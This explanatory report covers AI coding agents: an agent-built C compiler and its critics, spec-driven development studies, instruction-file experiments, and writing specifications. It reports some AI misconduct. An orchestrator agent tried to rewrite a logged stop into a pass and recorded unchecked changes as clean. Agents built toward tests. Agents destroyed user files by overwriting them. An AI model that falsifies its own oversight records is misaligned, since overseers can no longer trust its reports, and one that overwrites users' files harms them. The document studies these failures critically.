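In a short written brief, Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler that had no dependencies, was compatible with GCC, and could compile the Linux kernel and support several types of processor. Carlini also set a few structural constraints, but did not explain how to build any of it. One constraint was that the compiler had to convert C into an intermediate form in which each variable receives a value only once, because this makes it easier to apply several optimizations in turn.

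Carlini supplied the detail through tests. He gathered high-quality compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and added new tests after seeing which mistakes the agents made. The real programs mattered as much as the suites, because the previous model, Opus 4.5, had already produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

The kernel caused a different problem. It is one huge program, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference:

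1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the kernel works, the agents' compiler handled its share correctly.
3. If the kernel fails, the script gives some of the remaining files to GCC as well and tries again, which narrows down the faulty ones.

The random choice sent agents to different files, so they could fix different bugs at the same time. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search. With GCC as the reference, nobody had to write down what the machine code for each file should do.

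### How the agents worked and what Carlini designed

No agent managed the others. A script started a new session whenever one ended, and each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, an agent put a text file with a name such as `parse_if_statement.txt` in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished its task, it merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the file.

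Most agents took the next obvious problem, but Carlini gave a few of them permanent roles. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler itself faster, one worked on making the compiled programs efficient, one criticised the design from the viewpoint of a Rust developer, and one wrote documentation.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the feedback they gave. Each session began with no memory of the project, so the agents had to keep README and progress files up to date. The test scripts printed only a few lines, because long output would fill the context window. Left alone, an agent would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents so that together they covered more of the suite.

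Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini responded with a system that tested every change automatically and enforced the results more strictly. This kept faulty changes out but did not help the agents write better ones. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the compiler's remaining limitations but did not fully succeed, and concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

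### Slow programs and missing parts

According to Carlini, the compiled programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimizations turned off. An independent benchmark, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), compiled the database SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 operations. All the results were correct, but the times differed enormously:

| Operation | Compiled by GCC, no optimization | Compiled by the agents' compiler |
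|---|---|---|
| Insert 100,000 rows | 0.065 s | 0.113 s |
| Group the rows and sort the groups | 1.2 s | 8.4 s |
| Find rows whose value is missing from a second table | 0.047 s | 7,432 s |
| Whole benchmark | 10.3 s | 2 h 6 min |

The overall ratio is 737 to 1, but a single query accounts for about 98% of the slower time. Without it, the gap would be roughly tenfold. The benchmark's author blames the compiler's poor use of registers, the fast storage locations inside a processor. The compiler keeps almost every variable in slower memory instead, and that query supposedly repeats the delay a billion times.

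That explanation can't be complete. If each step takes four times as long, a billion steps take four times as long, not 158,000 times. The copy of SQLite compiled with GCC also could not have performed a billion steps in 0.047 seconds. The two copies probably ran the query in different ways, which would mean the agents' compiler introduced a fault that comparing query results does not reveal.

Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* reports much better results on another program, a simulator of a simple computer. The agents' compiler produced a program that ran 12% faster than unoptimized GCC's, but 2.76 times slower than the one GCC produced with its usual optimizations.

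GCC users choose how much to optimize with settings such as `-O2`. The agents' compiler accepts these settings but ignores them, and in the SQLite benchmark it produced identical files with and without `-O2`. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by an experienced compiler developer, found code in the compiler for an optimization that avoids calculating the same expression twice, but no sign of it in the compiled output of a few test programs.

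Carlini asked for an optimizing compiler and made one agent responsible for efficient output, but mentions no test with a speed target. An acceptance criterion could have required SQLite to finish a fixed set of queries in no more than twice the time it takes when compiled by GCC with optimization turned off. The compiler would have failed that test on the slow query above.

Agents can also fail to meet an explicit limit. On x86 processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for this stage has to fit into 32 KB. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 KB. Linux enforces the limit automatically, but Opus could not meet it, so the compiler uses GCC for this stage.

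The tools that run after the compiler were also unfinished. An assembler turns the compiler's output into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program. Carlini described the agents' versions as still somewhat buggy and used GCC's for the demonstration. In the independent benchmark, the compiler processed all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without error, but linking failed with 40,784 errors. The difference in tools may explain why Carlini got a working kernel and the benchmark did not. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *We tasked Opus 4.6 using agent teams to build a C Compiler* wondered whether the agents had lacked a test suite for this part, and pointed out that the standard GNU assembler could generate one.

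Other gaps appeared when people used the compiler in ways its tests didn't cover. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the "Hello world" example in the README did not compile on a fresh installation of Fedora or Ubuntu. The compiler searched the wrong folders for two standard files.

The compiler also accepts programs it should reject. Shape of Code found that it allows arithmetic on whole data structures and conflicting declarations of the same name. The review attributes this to training data, since published code rarely contains such errors. The choice of tests may also explain it, because Redis and SQLite contain valid C and building them doesn't check whether the compiler rejects invalid C. Rejecting invalid code is a negative requirement that needs its own tests. Shape of Code notes that a free collection already exists for the 80 relevant clauses of the C standard.

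### A textbook design

The best-known review is by Chris Lattner, who started LLVM, a widely used set of compiler components, and built the C compiler Clang on it. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) found that the agents' compiler had a classic structure from the first major commit. Even the names of some instructions and optimization steps, such as `GetElementPtr` and `Mem2Reg`, come from LLVM. Lattner saw nothing new in the compiler and compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project.

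The agents had borrowed the design of a whole program, much as they borrow libraries and web layouts. This was mostly useful here, because Carlini's brief contained little about structure. The agents filled in the rest from decades of compiler engineering, and other compiler developers recognise the resulting design. But a project that needs an unusual design would have to describe it in detail.

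How much of the code is borrowed is disputed. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access. That stopped them from looking up existing compilers, but not from reproducing what the model had learned in training. Lattner believes that Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, and says observers found close resemblances in standard headers and utility code. Shape of Code searched for a selection of the compiler's comments elsewhere and found no matches, although this would not detect code translated from another language. Lattner, who learned from GCC while building Clang, rejects the criticism that such learning is illegitimate.

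Carlini considers the quality of the Rust code reasonable but nowhere near that of an expert. Shape of Code found it surprisingly well organised but heavily abstracted, with long chains of function calls that only assign a single value at the end. The review also questions the code that calculates with decimal numbers during compilation, because it is seldom useful and creates more opportunities for errors. Some of that code is necessary, though, since C allows such calculations in the initial values of global variables.

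### Did the agents build for the tests?

Lattner's most serious criticism is that several design choices seem to aim at passing tests instead of solving the general problem. Lattner gives three examples:

- The optimizer reads the finished assembly text back in, instead of working on the intermediate form.
- The parser, which reads the C code, recovers poorly from errors and gets some unusual cases wrong.
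- The compiler does not seem to read the system's header files properly, and has the definitions its tests need written into it.

Lattner concludes from the last of these that the compiler won't work well far beyond its test suite.

Regehr (2026) tested this with random valid C programs from Csmith and YARPGen. His research group develops these generators to expose miscompilations, cases where a compiler silently produces a program that does the wrong thing. Another user had already found 14 miscompilations in 101 Csmith programs and 5 in 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr reduced each new failure to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to fix, with GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each generator exposed no miscompilations.

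The agents' compiler could therefore handle programs beyond its own tests. Regehr points out that it could easily have been limited to them. But the generators use only part of C and always produce valid programs, so this testing does not address the complaints about headers and error handling.

The bugs were also basic. In one, the compiler assumed that certain unsigned 32-bit numbers never exceeded 2,147,483,647, although they can be almost twice as large, and chose a division method that fails above that value. Regehr says a serious compiler would not contain such mistakes. Judging by Codex's summaries, at least seven of the 11 bugs were in optimization steps, so the optimizer was producing wrong programs, and it did little to make them faster.

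A coding agent wrote a second compiler, Axon, under a developer's supervision and checked it with a small set of benchmark programs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) reports that most random test inputs exposed a defect or led Axon to discard an optimization it could not prove correct. After a small number of repairs, new random inputs produced no such problems. Limited tests left many separate bugs in both compilers, but the design of each also worked for programs outside the tests.

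Regehr thinks many programmers could not write a compiler this capable in six months, but that people who work on production compilers would not find it useful even as a prototype. Carlini built it to find the limits of the model, not as a product. The README of the published code, *claudes c compiler*, advises against using it, explaining that a human wrote tests for Claude to pass but never gave it feedback on code quality.

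### A cheaper compiler and a rebuilt database

By the second half of 2026, agents could build a C compiler for much less money. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to write one in Rust for $44.38 in model fees. It has 219,676 lines, about twice as many as Carlini's, and passed all 220 programs in one test suite and 32 of 36 in another. On a fixed set of 100 Csmith programs, repairs raised passes from 61 to 93, and the other seven timed out even with Clang. This result is weaker evidence than Regehr's, because the agents repaired the compiler against the same 100 programs. The goal was also easier, since the compiler had to support only two related processor types and did not have to compile the Linux kernel.

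Cursor, the code editor company, reversed Carlini's method by giving its agents a written specification and hiding the tests. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how the agents rebuilt SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or internet access. Cursor then tested the result on millions of database queries with known answers. The agents did not know this test suite existed. Lin compared an older system for coordinating the agents with a newer one, in which planning agents made all the design decisions and avoided deciding the same question twice.

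With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed every test. The older system's program had 64,305 lines of "engine code" and the newer system's had 9,908. Lin does not define the term, and the count probably leaves out a lot, since the code Cursor published from a separate run has about 200,000 lines. Even so, one program was more than six times as long as the other, though both were built from the same manual and passed the same tests. The size depended on how the agents divided the work, which neither the manual nor the tests controlled.

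The published version also lacks features that SQLite's users rely on. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) lists the missing features as a command-line program, an interface for C programs, prepared statements (queries that a program can reuse with new values) and the file locks that keep two programs from damaging the same database. SQLite's documentation describes all of these, but the hidden tests check only whether queries return the right rows, so a database can get a perfect score without these features.

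## Specifications and instruction files kept with the code

Few teams have an 835-page manual or a ready-made test suite for the program they want to build. In spec-driven development, they first write their own specification, usually with an agent's help, and the agent then implements it. Many keep the specification in the project, where colleagues and later agents can read it. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found such files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, nearly all of them added since the start of 2025. One app generator produced 13,749 of these repositories, and only 923 of the total had 100 or more stars, so most are probably small projects or experiments.

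### What the tools prescribe

The best-known tools are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro, and OpenSpec from the company Fission AI. All three separate the specification from a plan or design, a list of tasks and the code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* explains the sequence in Spec Kit:

1. The developer describes what to build and why, and the agent expands this into a specification of the users, their goals and what counts as success.
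2. The developer names the technology, the architecture and any company rules, and the agent writes a technical plan.
3. The agent splits the plan into tasks that it can build and test separately. Instead of "build authentication", a task might be to register new users and check the format of their email addresses.
4. The agent carries out the tasks, and the developer reviews each change.

The developer is supposed to check every document before the agent continues. Spec Kit also has a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change in the project. Kiro writes its requirements as user stories with acceptance criteria. OpenSpec creates a specification for each change and later merges it into a lasting specification for that part of the system. Agarwal and colleagues compared the tools' documentation:

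| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one specification covers | A change | A feature | A change, or a lasting part of the system |
| Place for implementation detail | Plan file | Design file | Design file |
| Human approval | The user starts each step | Between phases | Not required |
| After the change | The team decides what to keep | The feature's specification stays current | The lasting specification stays current, and the change goes into an archive |
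| Check against the code | On request | Optional tests based on the requirements | On request |

GitHub promises that agents will guess less and that new code will fit into existing systems. It also says that changing direction is easy, since the developer only has to update the specification and have the agent write a new plan. The announcement contains no measurements to support these claims.

### How developers use them

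To compare these prescriptions with practice, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools, and analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 36,890 spec files from 266 active repositories. OpenSpec accounts for 78% of these files, so the repository figures mostly describe its users.

The guidance for OpenSpec and Spec Kit is to keep implementation detail out of the specification. A model classified 1,000 sampled specs, and its results suggest that 77.6% contain such detail anyway. In 58.2%, it takes up at least a section. Interviewees added it when they did not trust the agent with a difficult part, or when the agent could not know something, such as how an internal service works. Three quarters of the specs with implementation detail name specific functions, files, library versions or similar items. These references can go out of date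 when someone reorganises the code, even if the program still behaves the same way.

The files' short commit histories are weak evidence that nobody maintains them. Although 81.5% of the files have only one recorded commit, just over half of all the files are OpenSpec's archived records of finished changes, which have no reason to change again. Of these records, 95.4% have a single commit, compared with 47.4% of OpenSpec's lasting specifications, which should change with the program. The count also misses revisions made before a file moved, and OpenSpec moves every finished change to its archive.

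Most practitioners wrote specs only for larger jobs, skipping them for small bugs, one-off scripts and urgent repairs. An estimated 82% of the specs in the repositories describe new features. Skipping the spec saves time but leaves existing specs out of date. Suppose a spec sets a session to expire after 30 minutes, and a developer later asks the agent directly for 60. The spec no longer matches the correct code, which Agarwal and colleagues call spec decay. If the agent builds 60 minutes while the spec correctly requires 30, they call it implementation drift. An automatic comparison finds the same mismatch in both cases, so a person has to decide whether to correct the spec or the code.

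The method also depends on people reading the documents. Agents drafted most of the specs, and most interviewees who used the tools read the specs only in part or had another agent review them. Nearly everyone relied on tests that agents had written, and these tests, like CodeSpec's checks, can contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

Most participants found that specs made agents more reliable, but they could not separate this benefit from improvements in the models over the same period. One team on Reddit reported that the method typically used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team could not show that its code had improved.

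Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the developer's planning, which would also make the results of the experiment with 72 developers harder to interpret. They propose a test in which some developers write a spec that the agent never receives. The model's reasoning may also contribute. According to InfoQ's *When spec driven development pays off*, extra reasoning largely explains the gains on easier tasks, and specs are most worthwhile for hard tasks with many constraints.

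### Trials of the method

In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) describes trying Kiro, Spec Kit and a third tool, Tessl. Kiro turned a small bug into four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for a medium-sized feature that Böckeler never finished the feature, and believed that ordinary work with an agent would have been just as quick. The agent also wrote notes on the program's existing classes during planning, then wrongly treated the notes as requirements and wrote the same classes again.

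GitHub considers the method most powerful for adding features to existing systems, which is what this trial tested. Still, it was one person's trial of an early version. Böckeler also often writes some form of specification before using an agent, and objects mainly to using one elaborate process for jobs of every size.

Other teams at Thoughtworks, Böckeler's company, had mixed results with Spec Kit (Thoughtworks, 2026). One team found problems earlier by working through a specification, a plan and tasks before coding. But teams also got unnecessary defensive checks and long documents, and their instructions to the agent kept growing. Experienced engineers tended to benefit most.

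In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) examined the logs of a stricter process they had designed for Claude Code. The user had to approve each document before the next step. An agent called the orchestrator then gave each task to a separate executor agent, along with a list of the files that executor was allowed to change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the project's files with an earlier inventory. It was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared.

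The logs cover nine features in seven projects, although five of the nine were books, research material or a paper rather than software. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks, but two features were still under way and two others had been interrupted, so this is not a success rate.

A reviewer agent reported at least one blocking problem in the first version of 15 of the 20 documents with surviving reviews. Common complaints were unproven technical claims and acceptance criteria that depended on opinion. Nobody checked how many of the reported problems were real.

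The executors mostly kept to their files. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Only one of these came from an executor, and six came from a program that synchronised files with cloud storage. But the orchestrator stopped work in only four of the 11 cases and recorded some other undeclared changes as clean. Once, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived.

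Abdo and Brom didn't compare their results with runs that lacked these controls, so the study doesn't establish that the file lists kept the executors within bounds. It does show that a model can fail to follow a rule it is responsible for enforcing. Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run the checks and enforce the stops, much as ContextCov does with architecture rules.

### Instruction files and success rates

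A spec usually covers one feature or change, whereas an instruction file such as AGENTS.md applies to all work on a project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* tested whether these files help agents complete tasks. It used four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and compared runs with no file, with a file generated by an agent and, where available, with one written by the project's developers.

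| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by an agent | 300 from well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Generated by an agent | 138 from 12 lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by the developers | The same 138 | +2.4% | +19% |

None of these changes in success is statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The 19% is an average calculated from the published costs, although the paper calls it a maximum. GPT-5.2's cost rose by more than that, about 42%, from $0.38 to $0.54 per task.

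The costs rose because the agents ran more tests and searched and read more files. The two OpenAI models also used more reasoning. GPT-5.1 mini issued several commands to find the instruction file and read it repeatedly, although the file's contents were already in the context window.

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller experiment with newer models. Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex used GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python projects, with three attempts per task in each condition. The third condition replaced the instruction file with a set of pages that the agent could open as needed.

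| What the agent received | Claude Code, 15 tasks | Codex, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction file | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| The whole file | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages to open as needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are small enough to be chance, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Most tasks either always passed or always failed, and Khatri estimates that the design would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. The two studies together make a large general gain unlikely, but a gain of a few points remains possible.

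Khatri found no general rise in cost. In one project, the file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.44 times per attempt instead of 3.67, and finished about 23% sooner. This comparison covers at most five tasks, but it shows how a file could save time without changing whether the final code passes.

### Why following the file need not help

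The agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* did follow the instructions, as their use of the package tool uv showed. Following instructions does not necessarily help agents solve more tasks, for several reasons.

Much of a typical instruction file repeats what the agent can find by listing the folders and searching the code. Almost all the files that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the Qwen model generated contained an overview of the project, yet agents with a file did not reach the relevant code meaningfully sooner.

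The tests also check only behaviour, so they miss much of what instruction files are for, such as naming rules. The experiments therefore don't show whether the files led to code maintainers would prefer. The descriptions of the 138 tasks were also unusually complete because another agent had rewritten them to include the expected behaviour, which left fewer gaps for an instruction file to fill.

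Sometimes the agent lacks something that a general instruction file would not contain. Khatri examined failures in which only a few tests failed. In one, the agent had to renew a login token in advance, but its code instead retried after a request failed. In another, it knew which arguments to reject but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri concludes that agents fail because they lack skill, not knowledge of the project. That explanation fits the faulty check better than the token error, because a specification for the token task could have required renewal in advance.

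Finally, the instruction can be wrong. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code followed different conventions. The file might prescribe `print` for status messages while all the existing code used a logging library. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

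The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of the choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu trace this to how the model receives the information. The instruction file arrives as an instruction, while the code arrives as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that a command hidden in a web page can't take control of the agent. The same training can lead a model to follow an old rule instead of the code that has replaced it.

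Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to report the conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests. In this experiment, however, the file was always the outdated source. In the project that is removing the interface library MUI, the rule is newer than much of the code, so the same sentence could lead an agent to keep adding MUI imports. A team in that position should name that rule as an exception.

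### Detailed documents or short requests

Thoughtworks sees two camps forming, one that uses detailed specifications and defined steps, and another that trusts increasingly capable agents with little structure.

The first camp's best argument is that someone has to make the choices anyway. freeCodeCamp points out that developers with a spec make these choices before the agent does, while those without one discover them during testing. Drafting a spec can also reveal what the developer hasn't decided, as several people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed found when they read an agent's draft. The document also remains available after the chat ends. Work on one of Abdo and Brom's books ran in eight rounds over 15 days, and agents used the task lists and logs to resume it.

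A team can specify one small change, build it and revise the specification before the next, without settling the whole design in advance. Brooker (2026), in *Spec Driven Development isn’t Waterfall*, rejects the comparison with waterfall development. Breunig (2026), in *Learnings from a No-Code Library*, describes the method as a feedback loop in which developers have to keep the specification, tests and code consistent.

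The second camp can answer that people often find out what they want only by using an early version. Someone may not know whether a photo gallery should show a grid or one large picture until both are on the screen, so a detailed requirement written beforehand would only record a guess. Small steps also produce changes that a person can read. Böckeler considers small steps the best way to stay in control and would rather review code than piles of generated documents.

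Long documents also take up room in the context window. O'Reilly Radar's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* warns that agents gradually pay more attention to the code and stop updating the specification. It recommends specifying the next change instead of keeping a permanent prose description of the whole program.

None of these studies compares the two approaches on the same project over several months. *SWE-Clar* gives the first camp some support, since agents passed far more tasks with complete requirements than with the client's original request. But complete requirements already existed for every task in that benchmark. When nobody knows the requirements yet, a rough prototype may be the easiest way to find them, and some of Agarwal and colleagues' interviewees worked this way.

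Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) argues that total cost is usually lowest with a moderate amount of specification, with enough structure and examples to guide the agent and enough automatic tests to make review reliable. In the photo app, the rule on who may see a picture should be written down from the start, because a wrong guess could expose private photos. The layout of the gallery can wait until there is something to look at.

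### Is a complete specification already code?

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez challenges the idea that writing a specification is less work than programming. Gonzalez argues that for an agent to produce the right program reliably, the specification has to be so precise that it is code or very close to it, so the developer would be doing the same work in a different notation.

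Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that assigns work to coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification from which users can have an agent build their own version. It lists database fields with their types, includes sections of pseudocode, and gives this formula for the wait, in milliseconds, before the program retries a failed task:

delay = min(10000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum delay)

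The wait starts at 10 seconds and doubles each time up to a maximum, which is five minutes by default. A programmer could copy the line into most languages almost unchanged.

Even with this much detail, Claude Code produced a program with several bugs when Gonzalez asked it to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell. After Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a test task that only asked for an empty code repository. This was a single attempt in a less common language, so it doesn't show how often such builds fail. Gonzalez replies that an agent that struggles with Haskell can't reliably go beyond its training data. Gonzalez also cites the data format YAML, which has a very detailed specification and a public test suite, yet most programs that read it still don't fully follow the specification.

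One reply is that a specification doesn't have to settle everything. *The Spec-Code Gap* uses software writer Hillel Wayne's description of a specification as an abstraction that a set of programs can satisfy. Each added requirement makes the set smaller. The specification's writer can stop adding requirements once all the remaining programs are acceptable, even if they still differ.

A specification can even completely determine a program's output without describing how to compute it. For sorting, *The Specification Spectrum* contains a test that checks whether each number in the output is no larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list would pass, so the specification also needs a rule that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. Together, the two rules allow only one correct output for each input list, but they leave the sorting method open.

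Few programs have such a compact description, and Gonzalez is right that some parts need the precision of code. If the exact retry times matter, the formula is the clearest way to state them. Symphony's specification is still only about a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version of the program, so it leaves much for the agent to fill in. The build may have failed because of some of those gaps, or because the agent did not follow the specification.

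Gonzalez's other objection is that specifications used to make people think before they built, but a team that adopts them to save time may skip the thinking. Gonzalez considers parts of Symphony's specification to be AI-written text that only looks like a specification. Wayne's idea doesn't answer this objection, because an author who hasn't thought the program through can't tell which of the possible programs would be acceptable. The concern is serious because, according to the interviews with practitioners, agents now draft most specifications and many of the people who use them read only parts.

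## How to write a specification a code model can follow

Someone whose folders are full of copied photos and documents might send a coding agent this one-line request:

> Write a command-line tool that finds duplicate files and moves the extra copies to a review folder.

A command-line tool is a program that people run by typing a command. This one is small, but a wrong guess by the agent could destroy files. The specification developed here is an invented example that nobody has tested on an agent.

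### What the request leaves open

| Choice | What an agent might assume | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What is a duplicate? | A file with the same name and size | Two different documents named `notes.txt` count as copies |
| Which copy stays? | The first one the program finds | The result depends on the order in which the computer lists the files |
| Where do the extra copies go? | Directly into the review folder | Two files named `beach.jpg` from different folders collide |
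| Does the search include subfolders? | Yes | If the review folder is one of them, the program searches it too |
| Are empty files duplicates? | Yes, because their contents are equal | A program that needs one of the empty files stops working |
| What if the program can't read a file? | It stops with an error | Some of the copies have moved and others have not |

An agent might also add a delete option, a preview mode, a progress bar, a settings file or a database of earlier results. A preview would make sense in a tool that deletes files, but it is unnecessary here because the owner can inspect the copies in the review folder. A delete option would be harmful because it could cause the owner to lose files when using a tool that is supposed to be safe.

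### The EPIC framework

*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) examines what well-written specifications for coding agents contain. It takes seven qualities, such as being unambiguous, verifiable and consistent, from ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), an international standard for requirements engineering. It adds three for projects that also have a plan and a task list, including separating required behaviour from decisions about how to build it.

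The researchers scored the documents of 114 open-source projects from 0 to 3 on each quality. They then examined the top fifth of projects for each quality and sorted 5,675 passages into 40 practices. The practices fall into four groups, Expressive, Precise, Interpretable and Compartmentalized, abbreviated as EPIC. In interviews with 15 practitioners, a majority endorsed every practice.

The practices come from documents that scored well against a standard, which may not be the ones that led agents to write better code. The practitioners also judged the practices without trying them on their own projects. EPIC is therefore best used as a checklist of things to consider. The odds ratios from the experiment with 72 developers can't be used to rank the items either, because they mostly compare two whole templates.

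### Purpose, terms and exclusions

The specification begins with what the tool is for and what its terms mean:

- **Purpose:** The owner wants to collect exact copies in one place and decide there which ones to throw away.
- **Search folder and review folder:** The two folders that the owner names in the command, in that order.
- **Duplicates:** Files with exactly the same content. Names and dates do not matter.
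- **Skip:** Leave a file in place and print `skipped` and its path.
- **Ignore:** Leave a file in place and print nothing.
- **Stop:** Print an error message and end before moving any file.

Fourteen of the 15 practitioners endorsed defining terms and using them consistently. One described agents that used different names for the same concept. Without the definitions of "skip" and "ignore", an agent would have to decide for each problem whether to tell the owner about it.

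The exclusions come next:

- The tool does not look for similar files, such as two sizes of the same photo.
- It has no delete option, preview mode, settings file or record of earlier runs.
- It is not for folders that contain software projects, which may need identical files in several places.

Thirteen practitioners endorsed stating what a product should exclude. In one project that Claudino and colleagues examined, the product document described it as "a prompt flow editor, not a chat app", which rules out a likely misunderstanding in a few words. A list of exclusions can't cover everything an agent might add, so it should focus on additions that are likely or harmful.

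### One obligation per statement

The main behaviour takes seven requirements:

- **R1.** When the owner runs `python dupes.py SEARCH REVIEW`, the tool MUST search the search folder and each folder inside it.
- **R2.** The tool MUST leave one file from each group of duplicates in place.
- **R3.** The file that stays MUST be the one with the shortest path, counted in characters from the search folder.
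- **R4.** If several paths are equally short, the file whose path comes first in character-code order MUST stay.
- **R5.** The tool MUST move each other duplicate to the same relative path in the review folder, unless a later rule tells it to skip the file or stop.
- **R6.** The tool MUST print `moved` and the old path for each file it moves, in character-code order.
- **R7.** The last line MUST give the totals, as in `2 moved, 0 skipped`.

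R3 and R4 make up the tie-breaking rule. Copies often have longer names than the originals, as `beach (1).jpg` does, so keeping the file with the shortest path is reasonable. The date would be less reliable, because copying a file can change it. But someone who has carefully sorted their photos into folders might want `2024/Italy/beach.jpg` to stay and a loose `beach.jpg` to move, so only the owner can decide which rule to use.

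Under R5, `trip/beach.jpg` moves to `trip/beach.jpg` inside the review folder, so copies from different folders don't collide and the owner can see where each one came from.

Each statement is numbered and contains one obligation, so a person or an agent can check the statements one by one. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering, also recommends one thought per sentence. Details that define the same obligation can stay together. For example, one of the EPIC projects put a default depth of 8 and a maximum of 15 in a single requirement because both numbers define the same limit. One practitioner objected that splitting requirements could produce too many to track, which is a fair concern for a large program.

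The capital letters in "MUST" follow a convention from internet standards. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines "MUST" as an absolute requirement and "SHOULD" as one that allows exceptions for a good reason. A practitioner in the EPIC study said their team avoids "should" because an agent may treat it as optional. No experiment in the study compared the two words, but writing "must" takes no extra effort and makes the author decide whether a rule is binding.

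### Making "no file is ever deleted" precise

The most important property of this tool is that it never deletes a file. But an instruction that only forbids deletion is too narrow, because moving or renaming a file can overwrite another one.

AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* describes how a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, lost files while using Google's coding agent in July 2025. The agent tried to create a folder and did not detect that the command had failed. It then tried to move files into the missing folder. According to the database, the Windows move command renames a file when the destination does not exist. Each file therefore got the same name and overwrote the previous one, leaving only the last.

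A user of the code editor Cursor reported a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent's renaming command used a feature that did not work in the user's command-line program, so every file got the same new name and only one of about 883 pictures was left. The agent followed the user's instruction to leave other files alone, and about 250 in the same folder were untouched, but that instruction did not protect the files it was allowed to rename.

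In both cases the agent ran the commands itself, but a program it writes can fail in the same way. If the folder `review` does not exist on a Mac or Linux computer, Python's `shutil.move("b.txt", "review")` renames `b.txt` to `review`. Moving a second file the same way then overwrites the first.

The specification therefore counts copies. For any content *c*, such as the content of one photo:

copies of *c* in both folders before the run = copies of *c* in both folders after the run

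This invariant covers deletion, overwriting and accidental changes to a file's content. It becomes the next requirement, followed by two negative ones:

- **R8.** For each content, the two folders together MUST hold as many copies after a run as before it.
- **R9.** The tool MUST NOT replace an existing file.
- **R10.** The tool MUST NOT change anything outside the two folders.

R9 follows from R8, but it names the most likely way to break the invariant. INCOSE advises against repeating a requirement and against using "not". Avoiding "not" helps here, because the positive statement about copies covers more than a ban on deletion would. R10 is still simplest to write in the negative. EPIC likewise quotes a project that uses "MUST NOT" to protect a saved configuration.

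### Edge cases in EARS sentences

*EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* presents five sentence patterns that make the writer state when a requirement applies. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues developed them in 2009 at the engine maker Rolls-Royce, and Amazon's Kiro now uses them for acceptance criteria.

| When it applies | Sentence pattern | Aircraft engine | Duplicate finder |
|---|---|---|---|
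| Always | The system shall… | Prevent the engine from running too fast | Ignore each empty file |
| After an event | When…, the system shall… | When the aircraft commands continuous ignition, switch it on | When the owner runs the command, search the folder |
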